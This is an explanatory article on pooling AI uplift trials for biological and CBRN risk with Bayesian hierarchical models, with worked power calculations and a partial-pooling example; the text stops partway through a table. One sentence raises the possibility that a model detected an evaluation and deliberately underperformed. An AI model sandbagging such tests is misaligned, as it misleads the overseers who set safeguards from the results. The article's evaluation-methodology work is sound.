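# Bayesian hierarchical pooling of AI uplift trials across studies, models and tools

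## What an uplift trial measures and why one trial rarely settles the question

An uplift trial measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can do. Researchers give one group of participants an AI system and another group only the tools it would have had anyway, then compare the two groups' results on the same task. Bayesian hierarchical pooling is a statistical method for analysing several such trials together. It estimates the effect in each trial and the pattern across all of them in a single calculation, using evidence from all the trials to make each trial's estimate more precise.

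One reason to pool uplift trials is that many are small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Some biology studies are smaller than that median. For example, the two cohorts in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 10 and 47 people.

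### How a trial works

The simplest uplift trial randomly assigns participants to an AI arm or a control arm, where an arm is the group working under one condition. Each participant's outcome is often just success or failure against a criterion the researchers fixed beforehand. Because the arms differ in skill, motivation and all other participant traits only by chance, researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the AI if it is too large to be explained by chance. For example, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks for eight weeks, about half with the internet alone and half with the internet plus large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The staff who scored the work did not know which arm it came from.

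In safety research the control arm usually has the internet but no AI, which is hard to arrange. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, point out that search engines now build AI into their results and that AI writes some of the pages they link to. Control participants may also use a chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get hold of the drug. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but 4 of their 76 control participants still reported occasional use. If the AI helps, this leakage moves the measured difference towards zero.

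Uplift is the change in what people achieve that is due to AI access, compared with a stated baseline. It can be negative, and Paskov and colleagues call the word a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate the estimand. In an uplift trial, it is defined by the people, the task, the help they receive and the baseline. A result for undergraduates with a chatbot does not automatically apply to professionals with the same chatbot, or to undergraduates with a chatbot that can also run specialised software.

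### Why safeguards depend on the result

Developers and governments have tied safeguards to evaluations of this kind. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original 2023 policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded certain capability levels. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on July 8, 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 commits the company to maintaining at least a specified tier of protections once its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors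 do.

In 2025 several companies released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The width of a trial's uncertainty interval therefore matters as well as its central estimate. When a trial rules out very little, a cautious developer may take precautions it doesn't need, and an incautious one may treat the lack of proven uplift as proof of safety.

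### The vocabulary of a result

Take an invented trial of about the median size, with 50 people in each arm. Five succeed without AI and ten succeed with it.

The *risk ratio* is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, here 20% divided by 10%, or 2. ("Risk" is a medical term that here means only the probability of the outcome.) The *odds* of success are successes divided by failures, which is 10/40 = 0.25 with AI and 5/45 = 0.11 without. The *odds ratio* is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it, or 2.25. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare but diverge as it becomes more common. If AI raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, the risk ratio is 1.33 but the odds ratio is 2.67, so a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for the risk ratio can badly overstate the effect. Analysts often use the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is 0.81 in the first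 example. On that scale, zero means no effect, and doubling the odds is as far from zero as halving them.

The *standard error* describes how far an estimate would typically stray from the truth if the researchers could repeat the trial many times with new participants. For a log odds ratio it is approximately the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts:

√(1/10 + 1/40 + 1/5 + 1/45) = 0.59

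The smallest count, the five successes in the control arm, contributes more to this sum than the other three counts combined. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.81 and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.71 to 7.1. Over many repeated trials, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value. This one includes 1, which would mean no effect, so by the usual convention the result is not statistically significant, although twice as many people succeeded with AI.

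*Statistical power* is the probability that a trial will give a significant result if the true effect has a given size. If AI raises success from 10% to 20%, a trial with 50 people per arm has a power of about 29%, so it will fail to give a significant result about seven times in ten.

Bayesian analysis assigns probabilities to the possible values of the effect. The *prior* is the probability distribution for the effect before seeing the data, and the *posterior* is the distribution after combining the prior with the data. Suppose an analyst's prior is that the odds ratio is probably near 1, with a 95% chance of lying between 0.38 and 2.7. After the invented trial, the posterior centres on an odds ratio of 1.4, with a 95% *credible interval* from 0.67 to 3.0. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the odds ratio lies in that interval. Many people wrongly interpret confidence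 intervals this way. The probability that AI raises the odds is 81%. The posterior is narrower than the trial's own interval because the prior added information, so the extra precision is only as reliable as the prior.

### The arithmetic of small trials

To detect a difference between a success rate of p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, using a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, a trial needs about this many people in each arm:

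n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. The same doubling of success costs very different numbers of people, depending on how hard the task is:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 20% | 40% | 82 |

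Tasks that model a serious threat tend to fall in the top row, because we would learn little about AI from a task that most novices could finish with a search engine. The median trial has 110 people, with 55 in each arm. When 10% of the controls succeed, a trial of that size reaches 80% power only if AI slightly more than triples the success rate.

Researchers also have to guess the success rates before they start. Hong and colleagues planned for roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it, but fewer than 7% succeeded in either arm. They found no significant difference on their main outcome, and their confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are about as compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters as with AI multiplying it by two and a half.

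A non-significant result from a trial with low power is only weak evidence of no uplift, though people often read it as a finding of no uplift. Hong and colleagues put their power to detect an odds ratio of 2 at about 36%. If AI doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would still produce a non-significant result about 64% of the time, compared with about 95% if AI had no effect. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should therefore move from 50% to about 60% in favour of no effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework for studies of this type, warns against inferring no effect from a non-significant result without considering power and precision.

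To show that uplift is small, a trial needs an interval whose upper end lies below the size that would cause concern. This takes more people than detecting uplift of that size. If the true success rate is 10% in both arms, a trial needs about 295 people per arm for an 80% chance that its 95% interval will exclude a doubling of that rate. It would need 199 per arm for the same chance of detecting a real doubling.

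### What each added model or tool costs

A developer usually wants to know about specific setups rather than "AI" in general, such as how a new model compares with the last one, how much search helps, or what happens with an agent that can carry out steps on its own. A trial has to split its participants among these questions.

Suppose 150 people take part in a trial and about 30% succeed. With two arms of 75, the standard error of the log odds ratio is about 0.36, and the 95% interval runs from about half the estimated odds ratio to about double it. With six arms of 25, one control and five AI, the standard error of each comparison with the controls is about 0.62, and the interval runs from less than a third of the estimate to more than three times it. The power to detect a true doubling of the odds falls from about one half to about one fifth. A larger control arm helps a little, because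 all five comparisons use it. With 45 controls and 21 people in each AI arm, the standard error falls to 0.58. Reducing it to 0.36 with six equal arms would take 450 participants.

Rare outcomes make the split worse. At a success rate of 5%, an arm of 25 people has a 28% chance of having no successes, and the ordinary formula for the odds ratio then fails.

A split trial also tends to overstate the effect of whichever AI looks best. In the six-arm design, an AI arm shows significant uplift only if its observed odds ratio exceeds about 3.3, so an AI that truly doubles the odds will look much stronger than it is whenever its result is significant. Even if none of the five AI systems had any effect, the best-looking one would typically show an odds ratio of around 1.7, because it is the highest of five noisy estimates.

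Questions about combinations need even larger samples. To learn whether a search tool adds more to one model than to another, researchers need four arms (each model with and without the tool) and must estimate a difference between two differences. With 150 people at 30% success, the standard error of that estimate is 0.71, twice the 0.36 of a two-arm comparison. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, which explains the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that testing an interaction requires about four times the sample of a main effect. This rule applies when the two effects are equally large. An interaction half as large as the main effect needs sixteen times the sample.

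Bigger trials would help, but they are expensive, and new models can come out before a trial ends. Two became available to the AI arm of the Hong trial while it was running. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers can't simply rerun a trial on the next model, as they would a set of exam questions, because they would have to recruit new participants each time. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) write that some readers took the Hong result as a sign that hands-on skill is the real barrier, while others blamed the models of mid-2025. Their analysis of the participants' conversations showed that those models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A trial ten times the size, run on the same models, would have measured their effect more precisely but would not have shown how much newer models help.

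Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical power, because people and settings vary too much for formal hypothesis tests. They recommend instead a rich description of how participants use the AI. In their pilot, three of five people succeeded at the first attempt with AI, and one of five without it. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about half the time. Their advice is good for finding out why AI helps or fails, but it does not give a developer the size of the effect, and the developer needs at least a rough estimate to decide on safeguards.

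### Three ways to use several trials

Once several trials exist, an analyst can treat them separately, merge them or pool them partially.

Analysing each trial alone allows for the differences between them but ignores what they have in common. Ten small trials each give a wide interval, and a reader who counts the significant results may conclude that all ten failed, even when the combined evidence points clearly in one direction.

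The opposite extreme is to pool all the participants as if they had taken part in one large trial. This makes the interval narrow, sometimes misleadingly so. For example, one trial might use an easy task on which half the participants succeed with or without AI, with 80 people in the AI arm and 20 controls. Another might use a hard task on which 5% succeed either way, with 20 people in the AI arm and 80 controls. AI has no effect in either trial, but the pooled data show 41 of 100 participants succeeding with AI and 14 of 100 without it. The apparent risk ratio of 2.9 arises entirely because most of the AI group did the easy task and most of the controls did the hard one. Comparing arms within each trial and then averaging the comparisons removes this false effect. But if the analyst also assumes that every trial has the same true effect, the interval will be too narrow whenever the true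 effects differ.

Partial pooling estimates each trial's effect from its own data and the other trials' data, in proportions calculated from the statistical model. Each estimate draws heavily on the other trials when results differ by no more than chance would explain, and stays closer to its own trial's result when they differ by more. Estimates from small, noisy trials move furthest towards the group average. This movement, called shrinkage, lowers estimates that are high partly by luck, such as that for the best of the five arms above. Hong and colleagues used partial pooling within their one trial, across its five tasks. Used across trials, it should give a steadier estimate for each model and tool. It also estimates how much true effects vary between studies, which a single trial cannot show.

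Pooling depends on three assumptions. The trials must measure effects similar enough to put on one scale. They must not share a flaw, because pooling averages out chance errors but not shared biases. If participants in the control arms use AI and this lowers every estimate, the pooled estimate will also be too low, but it will appear more precise. Finally, the trials available to the analyst must not be selected for striking results. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, for proprietary or security reasons.

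The analyst must also assume exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the results we have no reason to expect a larger effect in one study than in another. Without adjustment, this is plainly false for AI trials. We would expect more uplift from a late-2026 model than from a mid-2025 one, and probably more from a model with specialised tools than from the same model in a chat window. The analyst therefore has to include terms for model family and tool condition in the statistical model, and then needs to assume exchangeability only for the remaining differences.

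## Collecting the trials and putting their results on one scale

Before pooling trials, an analyst has to make sure that the trials address the same question and that their results are in the same units. The analyst writes down the estimand, sets the rules for including trials, extracts the data, and converts each result to a common measure, in that order. An analyst who leaves the inclusion rules until last will already know which trials raise the pooled estimate, and may keep or drop them for that reason without noticing.

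### Fixing the question and the rules

For a pool of biology trials, the estimand might be the log odds ratio of success on a biology task, comparing novices who have the internet plus a particular model and set of tools with novices who have only the internet. The analyst should also count all participants in the arm the researchers assigned them to. A control participant who secretly used a chatbot stays in the control arm, because removing such people would undo the random assignment.

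The analyst also has to choose whether the estimand describes a model with or without safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may help less than the same model without refusals. In trials that compare teams, the unit of analysis is the team, so a team that hands in one plan is one observation, however many people worked on it.

The inclusion rules should refer only to a trial's design. A reasonable set would require human participants, a concurrent control arm without AI, and an outcome that the researchers chose in advance. The headline results of most trials are already public, so few analysts can write these rules without knowing them. The best alternative is to register the rules publicly and have someone who sees only the methods sections apply them.

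*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by Amazon researchers and outside experts, compares eleven studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift, including its own. The list is a useful starting point. Two of the studies fail the rules above because a 2023 classroom exercise had no control arm, and a 2025 Amazon test had three experts score material from 120 prompts without comparing people with and without AI. None of the eleven pools results from separate trials. The only Bayesian hierarchical model on the list is the one Hong and colleagues used within their single trial.

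### The public trials

The table below shows the nine remaining trials and a further Anthropic series described in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The trials by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND are mainly of historical interest, because they tested GPT-4 and models from the summer of 2023. A dash marks a detail missing from both papers' comparisons, which an analyst would have to take from the original report.

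| Trial | Participants | AI and tools | Task and time | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 red-team cells | Models of summer 2023, internet | Attack planning; – | Internet | No significant difference in plan viability (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 and a research version, internet | Biological threat tasks; – | Internet | Mild uplift at most, not significant after correction |
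| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Two versions of Claude 3 | Mixed CBRN tasks; – | – | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic laboratory trial, 2025 | 8 people | Claude, version – | Laboratory work; – | – | No evidence of uplift |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 laboratory novices | ChatGPT o1 with deep research, internet | Three-day laboratory protocol, two attempts | Internet | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
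| Anthropic acquisition trial, 2025 | 8–10 per group | Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, safeguards removed, internet | Written plan; up to two days | Internet | 2.53 times the control result (Opus 4), 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) |
| Anthropic virology protocol trials, 2025 | – | Claude Opus 4 or Opus 4.5 | Virology protocol; – | – | 1.82 times the control score (Opus 4), 1.97 times (Opus 4.5) |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | LLMs of mid-2025, internet | Laboratory tasks; eight weeks | Internet | Risk ratio between 0.24 and 2.62 |
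| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | 57 novices | Several LLMs, Deep Research, internet | Eight sets of computer-based tasks; up to 13 hours each | Internet | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 non-experts | One pre-release model | Written plans in four domains; six hours, and four more to revise | Search engine | Material uplift in the radiological domain only |

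Only three of the ten rows in this table have enough figures to go on the log odds scale: the ten-person pilot, the Hong trial and the 57-person study by Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The others give only a verdict, a p-value or a ratio. RAND's p-value of 0.64, for example, means the estimated difference was a little under half its standard error, but it doesn't show which group did better.

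### Two pairs of Anthropic ratios

Some writers quote Anthropic's uplift for Claude Opus 4 as 2.53 and others as 1.82. The two numbers come from different trials.

The figures of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 come from a trial in which participants planned how someone might acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), two contracting firms supplied the participants and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported the results in the *System card* (2025) it published with the two models. It concluded from its biological tests as a whole that it could not rule out the level of uplift that calls for its ASL-3 safeguards, and it released Opus 4 with those safeguards.

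Anterola and colleagues attribute the 1.82 for Opus 4 and the 1.97 for Opus 4.5 to expert uplift trials that used raw protocol scores. That description matches the "ASL-4 virology uplift trial" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. ASL-4, the tier above ASL-3, concerns help to more capable actors. An analyst who compared the 2.53 for Opus 4 with the 1.97 for Opus 4.5 would conclude that uplift fell, but the protocol trials show a slight rise.

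Even that rise may be noise. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the ratios had no confidence intervals. The ratio of 1.97 fell just short of Anthropic's preset threshold of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, which could reflect chance, a real decline, or the model detecting the test and deliberately underperforming.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 covers two trials, one on creative biology and one on virology protocols, so "the Anthropic uplift trial" no longer refers to a single study. For the later Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues quote only a finding in words, that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. This finding can't be included in a statistical model without the scores behind it.

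### Extracting the data

The extraction sheet should have one row per arm. Each row needs the number of people assigned, the number who finished, and either the count of successes or the mean and standard deviation of the scores. It also needs the exact model version, the tools, the state of the safeguards, the time allowed, any training in using AI, and the restrictions on the controls. If two AI arms share a control group that does unusually well or badly by chance, both comparisons shift in the same direction. Recording each arm separately lets the model account for this, which a list of odds ratios would not reveal.

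Some trials can't be coded under a single model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* let participants with AI switch freely between models from several developers. About a third of the messages went to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4 became available only halfway through. Participants used the Deep Research tool, which searches the web and writes reports, in 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI. The odds ratio of 4.16 therefore describes access to several models and tools together, and an analyst shouldn't assign it to any one model family.

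The same figure also combines very different tasks. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the mean score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without. On a long virology design task, the mean was 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without, possibly because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. When a trial reports results by task, the analyst should extract each task's result separately.

Two people should independently extract the data from the original reports. Other researchers' summaries are useful for finding trials but are an unreliable source of data. In their table of results by model, Anterola and colleagues put RAND's finding of no significant uplift in the row for GPT-4o, although RAND tested models from 2023. Pooling by model family would then assign GPT-4o a result from a trial that didn't include it. Gupta and colleagues write in their text that OpenAI's evaluations had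 no control groups or randomisation, but their table lists OpenAI's 2024 study as a randomised trial. They also discuss the RAND trial twice in one paragraph, in a way that could lead a reader to enter it as two studies.

### Converting to log odds ratios

The log odds ratio suits pooling because it has no ceiling. When 60% of controls succeed, the risk ratio can't exceed 1.67, so a trial with an easy task will show a small risk ratio however good the AI is. After pooling, the analyst can turn an odds ratio (OR) back into a risk ratio for any baseline success rate p₀:

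risk ratio = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR)

The abstract of the Scale AI and SecureBio study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and Gupta and colleagues repeat the figure as accuracy uplift. But the interval around it is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5. With a baseline of 30%, the same odds ratio would mean a risk ratio of only 2.1.

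When a report gives a 95% interval for a ratio, the analyst can recover the standard error on the log scale:

SE = [ln(upper limit) − ln(lower limit)] / 3.92

This gives 0.24 for the Scale AI and SecureBio study and 0.61 for the Hong trial. The Hong interval is for a risk ratio, but with so few successes the odds ratio is nearly the same. The study with 57 people therefore looks far more precise than the trial with 153. It had more successes, but many of its answers also came from the same few people.

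#### Repeated answers

Ten of the 57 participants answered nearly all the short questions. The study's allocation table implies roughly 390 answers from them, or about 39 each. Answers from one person resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of answers from different people. If each person works in only one arm and gives m answers, the variance is larger than for independent answers by a factor of about

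1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two answers by the same person. Suppose ten people in an arm each answer 20 questions and ρ is 0.2. The factor is 4.8, and the 200 answers are worth about 42 independent ones.

The ten participants in the real study alternated between working with and without AI, so each person's general ability affects both conditions and largely cancels out. But people also differ in how much they gain from AI, and that variation doesn't cancel. If the gain in log odds has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, the standard error for ten people can't fall below 0.5/√10, or about 0.16, however many questions they answer. Before using a published interval, the analyst should check that it allows for both kinds of variation.

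#### No successes in an arm

A traditional remedy for an arm without successes is to add 0.5 to every count. This can produce a spurious effect when the arms differ in size. For example, if nobody succeeds among 20 people with AI or among 80 controls, adding 0.5 to each count gives an odds ratio of 3.9 in favour of AI.

A better approach is to fit the statistical model to the raw counts, treating the number of successes in each arm as binomial, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. A count of zero then needs no adjustment. If both arms have zero successes, the trial provides almost no information about the odds ratio, but it shows that the task was too hard for either group. This happened on one of the three coding tasks in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. The analyst should keep such results, because a decision about safeguards depends on the absolute success rate as well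 as the ratio.

#### Plan scores

In several trials, experts grade written plans, so there is no count of successes. The usual conversion starts with the standardised mean difference d, which is the difference between the two arms' mean scores divided by the within-arm standard deviation. Multiplying d and its standard error by π/√3, or about 1.81, gives an approximate log odds ratio and its standard error.

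Suppose 45 people work with AI and score, on average, 0.4 standard deviations above 92 controls. The log odds ratio is 0.73, with a standard error of 0.33, and the odds ratio is about 2.1, with an interval from 1.1 to 4.0. The calculation assumes that scores have a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in both arms, and that "success" means scoring above a fixed cut-off. It doesn't show whether a plan above the cut-off would work. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' ratings in their trial are projections, because nobody carried out the plans.

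The conversion needs results from both arms. Gupta and colleagues report the experts' average estimates of how likely the AI-assisted plans were to succeed, but measuring uplift also requires the same averages for the control plans. Their chart of differences between groups is more useful, but an analyst would still need the standard deviations.

#### Ratios without intervals

Anthropic's 2.53 is a ratio of rubric scores, not a risk ratio, which would compare the proportions of people who succeeded. A ratio of scores depends on where the scale starts. If controls average 10 points and the AI group averages 20, the ratio is 2. If the rubric gains ten easy points that everybody earns, the ratio drops to 1.5, even though the AI helped just as much. The standardised difference is the same in both cases, so the analyst should look for each arm's mean and standard deviation in the system card or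 ask the developer for them.

If they can't be found, the analyst can still estimate how uncertain the ratio might be. With nine people per group and a standard deviation equal to half the mean in each, the 95% interval around 2.53 would run from about 1.6 to 4.0. If the standard deviation were 80% of the mean, the interval would run from about 1.2 to 5.3. These guesses are good enough for a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the conclusion depends on a doubtful input, but they shouldn't enter the main analysis as data.

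#### Crossover designs

In a crossover design, the same people work both with and without AI. This can save many participants, but the analyst needs to know how strongly each person's two scores are correlated. If n people have scores with standard deviation s in both conditions and the correlation is r, the standard error of the average change is

s × √[2(1 − r)/n]

If 45 people are each scored twice, with a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.6 between the two scores, the standard error of the mean difference is 2.7 points. An analyst who treated the two sets of scores as coming from different people would get 4.2. Reports often leave out the correlation.

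The order of the conditions is a bigger problem. In the Amazon trial, one group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement on the second day combines the effect of the AI with the effect of four more hours' work. Another group used the model from the start, and its plans can be compared with everyone else's first-day plans, including those that were later revised. The pooled analysis should use this comparison, which matches the estimand above much better, and exclude the revised versions.

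### Why participant-level data are better

Many of these problems disappear if the researchers share individual participant data, meaning one record for each person in place of a summary for each arm. Romero-Severson and colleagues published a table of all ten people in their pilot, with a pass or fail for each day of each attempt and a final laboratory check for the intended product. From it, a reader can calculate the result in three ways:

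| Definition of success | With AI | Internet only | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2.7 |
| Laboratory confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2.3 |

Changing the definition can cut the odds ratio by more than half, even though the data come from the same ten people. All these estimates are extremely uncertain, and the interval for the first runs from 0.35 to about 100. With participant-level data, the analyst can apply a single definition to every trial. The first attempt is probably the best choice here, because an expert briefly guided participants who got stuck before their second attempt.

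The table also resolves an inconsistency in the paper's count of successful control participants. The text says one more succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two in all, but gives the total as three of five. The individual records show two further successes, so the correct total is three.

Analysts also need participant records to estimate the correlations in crossover trials and between repeated answers from the same person. With these records, they can apply one cut-off to plan scores from trials that used the same rubric, and adjust for participants' earlier experience with AI. The pilot's table fits on part of a page and lists only group, attempt and outcome. A developer worried about releasing dangerous information could publish a similar table for a sensitive trial without the plans or conversations.

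### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmark evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of test questions by itself. Some of the criteria are easy to apply to trials with people, including those that call for the exact model version, a description of the safeguards active during testing, and a measure of uncertainty. For full credit on one criterion, a developer must also state whether it registered in advance what results would change its conclusion.

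In an appendix, McCaslin and colleagues give preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, which the standard does not yet fully cover. They recommend that researchers explain how they chose the task, recruited participants and defined "novice". Researchers should also be clear about what a small sample can show, and describe how they kept the control group from using AI and participants from helping one another. They should report the training participants received in using AI, the models and tools available, and whether safeguards were on.

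Following these recommendations would fill most of the columns in an extraction sheet, apart from the results. None of them covers participant-level data, or the standard deviations and correlations needed for conversion. For general trial reporting, McCaslin and colleagues point to two sets of medical guidelines, CONSORT for reporting randomised trials and SPIRIT for their protocols. Pooling uplift trials would benefit most from a short addition to STREAM recommending that trials report the number of successes, or the mean and standard deviation, for every task in every arm.

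Where details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Anthropic described a similar arrangement in the Opus 4.5 system card, writing that the UK and US institutes would receive a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report. An institute that received such reports from several developers could pool trial results that are unavailable to outsiders.

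### Unpublished trials

Even perfect extraction covers only the trials that someone chose to report. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute checked seven developers for human uplift trials. It listed one, Anthropic's acquisition trial, and none for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The Institute evidently didn't count OpenAI's 2024 trial, so a company listed with none may have run trials that the Institute didn't count or that the company kept private.

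In medicine, selective publication usually exaggerates effects because positive results are more likely to be published. For uplift trials, the direction of the bias is harder to guess. Academic researchers may find it easier to publish a striking effect, while developers have a commercial reason to prefer reassuring results. A team that finds large uplift may also withhold the details to avoid helping an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues describe a subtler form of selection, in which companies report only tests of models with safeguards in place. Those tests can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if users got around the safeguards.

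Statistical tests for missing studies check whether small trials show larger effects than big ones. They work poorly with fewer than about ten trials, and here differences in task and model could produce the same pattern. It is more useful to list every known trial, including those without results, and calculate how much the missing results could change the pooled estimate.

Suppose the published trials give a pooled log odds ratio of 0.7 (an odds ratio of 2.0) with a standard error of 0.2, and three unpublished trials each have an estimated log odds ratio of zero with a standard error of 0.45. If all the trials share one true effect, including the unpublished ones lowers the pooled odds ratio to about 1.55. If that drop would change a decision about safeguards, obtaining the three results is worth more than any refinement of the statistical model.

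## Fitting the basic partial-pooling model

Once each trial has a log odds ratio and a standard error, an analyst can pool the trials with a two-level model. The first level describes how far each trial's result differs from its true effect by chance, and the second describes how much the true effects vary across trials. This basic model assumes exchangeability, so it suits trials of similar AI models with similar tools.

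### The two levels

In symbols, the model is

yᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, sᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The sign ~ means "follows the distribution", and Normal(a, b) is a bell curve with mean a and variance b. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The other symbols are:

- i, the number of the trial, from 1 to k
- yᵢ, the observed log odds ratio in trial i
- sᵢ, its standard error, which the model treats as known
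- θᵢ, the true effect in trial i, meaning the log odds ratio that researchers would find if they ran the same trial with unlimited participants
- μ, the average of the true effects
- τ, the between-study standard deviation of the true effects

If τ is zero, every trial has the same true effect. If τ is 0.5, about 95% of true odds ratios lie within a factor of 2.7 of the typical one.

Each trial's "true effect" θᵢ includes any bias from how the researchers ran the trial. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, write θᵢ as an unbiased effect plus a bias. If control participants secretly use chatbots, that bias is part of θᵢ, and recruiting more people won't remove it. A bias shared by all the trials shifts μ, while biases that vary between trials increase τ.

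Chance errors and real differences between trials are independent, so their variances add up. This gives a one-line version of the model, which Röver (2017), in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package*, calls the marginal form:

yᵢ ~ Normal(μ, sᵢ² + τ²)

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose for the moment that we know μ and τ. Before seeing trial i, our distribution for θᵢ is Normal(μ, τ²). After seeing its result, Bayes' rule multiplies that distribution by the probability of the result, so the posterior for θᵢ is proportional to

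exp[−(yᵢ − θᵢ)² / 2sᵢ²] × exp[−(θᵢ − μ)² / 2τ²]

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve. Its peak is where the slope of the combined exponent is zero:

(yᵢ − θᵢ) / sᵢ² = (θᵢ − μ) / τ²

Solving for θᵢ gives the partially pooled estimate:

estimate of θᵢ = λᵢμ + (1 − λᵢ)yᵢ, where λᵢ = sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + τ²)

The shrinkage weight λᵢ is the share of the variance in yᵢ that comes from chance. If chance accounts for 70% of it, the estimate moves 70% of the way from the trial's own result to the average. A large, precise trial has a small λᵢ, so its estimate hardly moves. λᵢ is 1 when τ is zero, which gives every trial the same estimate, and approaches zero as τ grows, which leaves each estimate close to the trial's own result. The posterior variance is (1 − λᵢ)sᵢ², which is always smaller than the trial's own sᵢ².

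### Four trials by hand

In an invented example, four trials have log odds ratios of 1.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4, with respective standard errors of 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. None is significant by itself, because every estimate is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

When τ = 0, the best estimate of μ is an average of the trial results, each weighted by one over its variance. The variances are 0.64, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.25, so the weights are 1.56, 6.25, 2.78 and 4.00, which add up to 14.59. The weighted results add up to 6.60, so the average is 6.60/14.59 = 0.45. Its standard error is one over the square root of the total weight, or 1/√14.59 = 0.26.

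Now let τ = 0.5. This adds τ² = 0.25 to every variance, making them 0.89, 0.41, 0.61 and 0.50. The new weights are 1.12, 2.44, 1.64 and 2.00. They add up to 7.20, and the weighted results add up to 3.87. The average becomes 3.87/7.20 = 0.54, with a standard error of 1/√7.20 = 0.37.

The average rises because the weights become more equal. The second trial is the most precise and has the lowest result, and its share of the total weight falls from 43% to 34%. The standard error rises because the model now allows the true effect to vary between trials, and there are only four trials. Even with unlimited participants in each, the standard error of μ could not fall below τ/√4 = 0.25.

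The shrinkage formula then gives an estimate for each trial. For the first, λ is 0.64/0.89 = 0.72, so the estimate is 0.72 × 0.54 + 0.28 × 1.2 = 0.72.

| Trial | Observed result (standard error) | Shrinkage weight λ | Estimate after pooling (standard deviation) |
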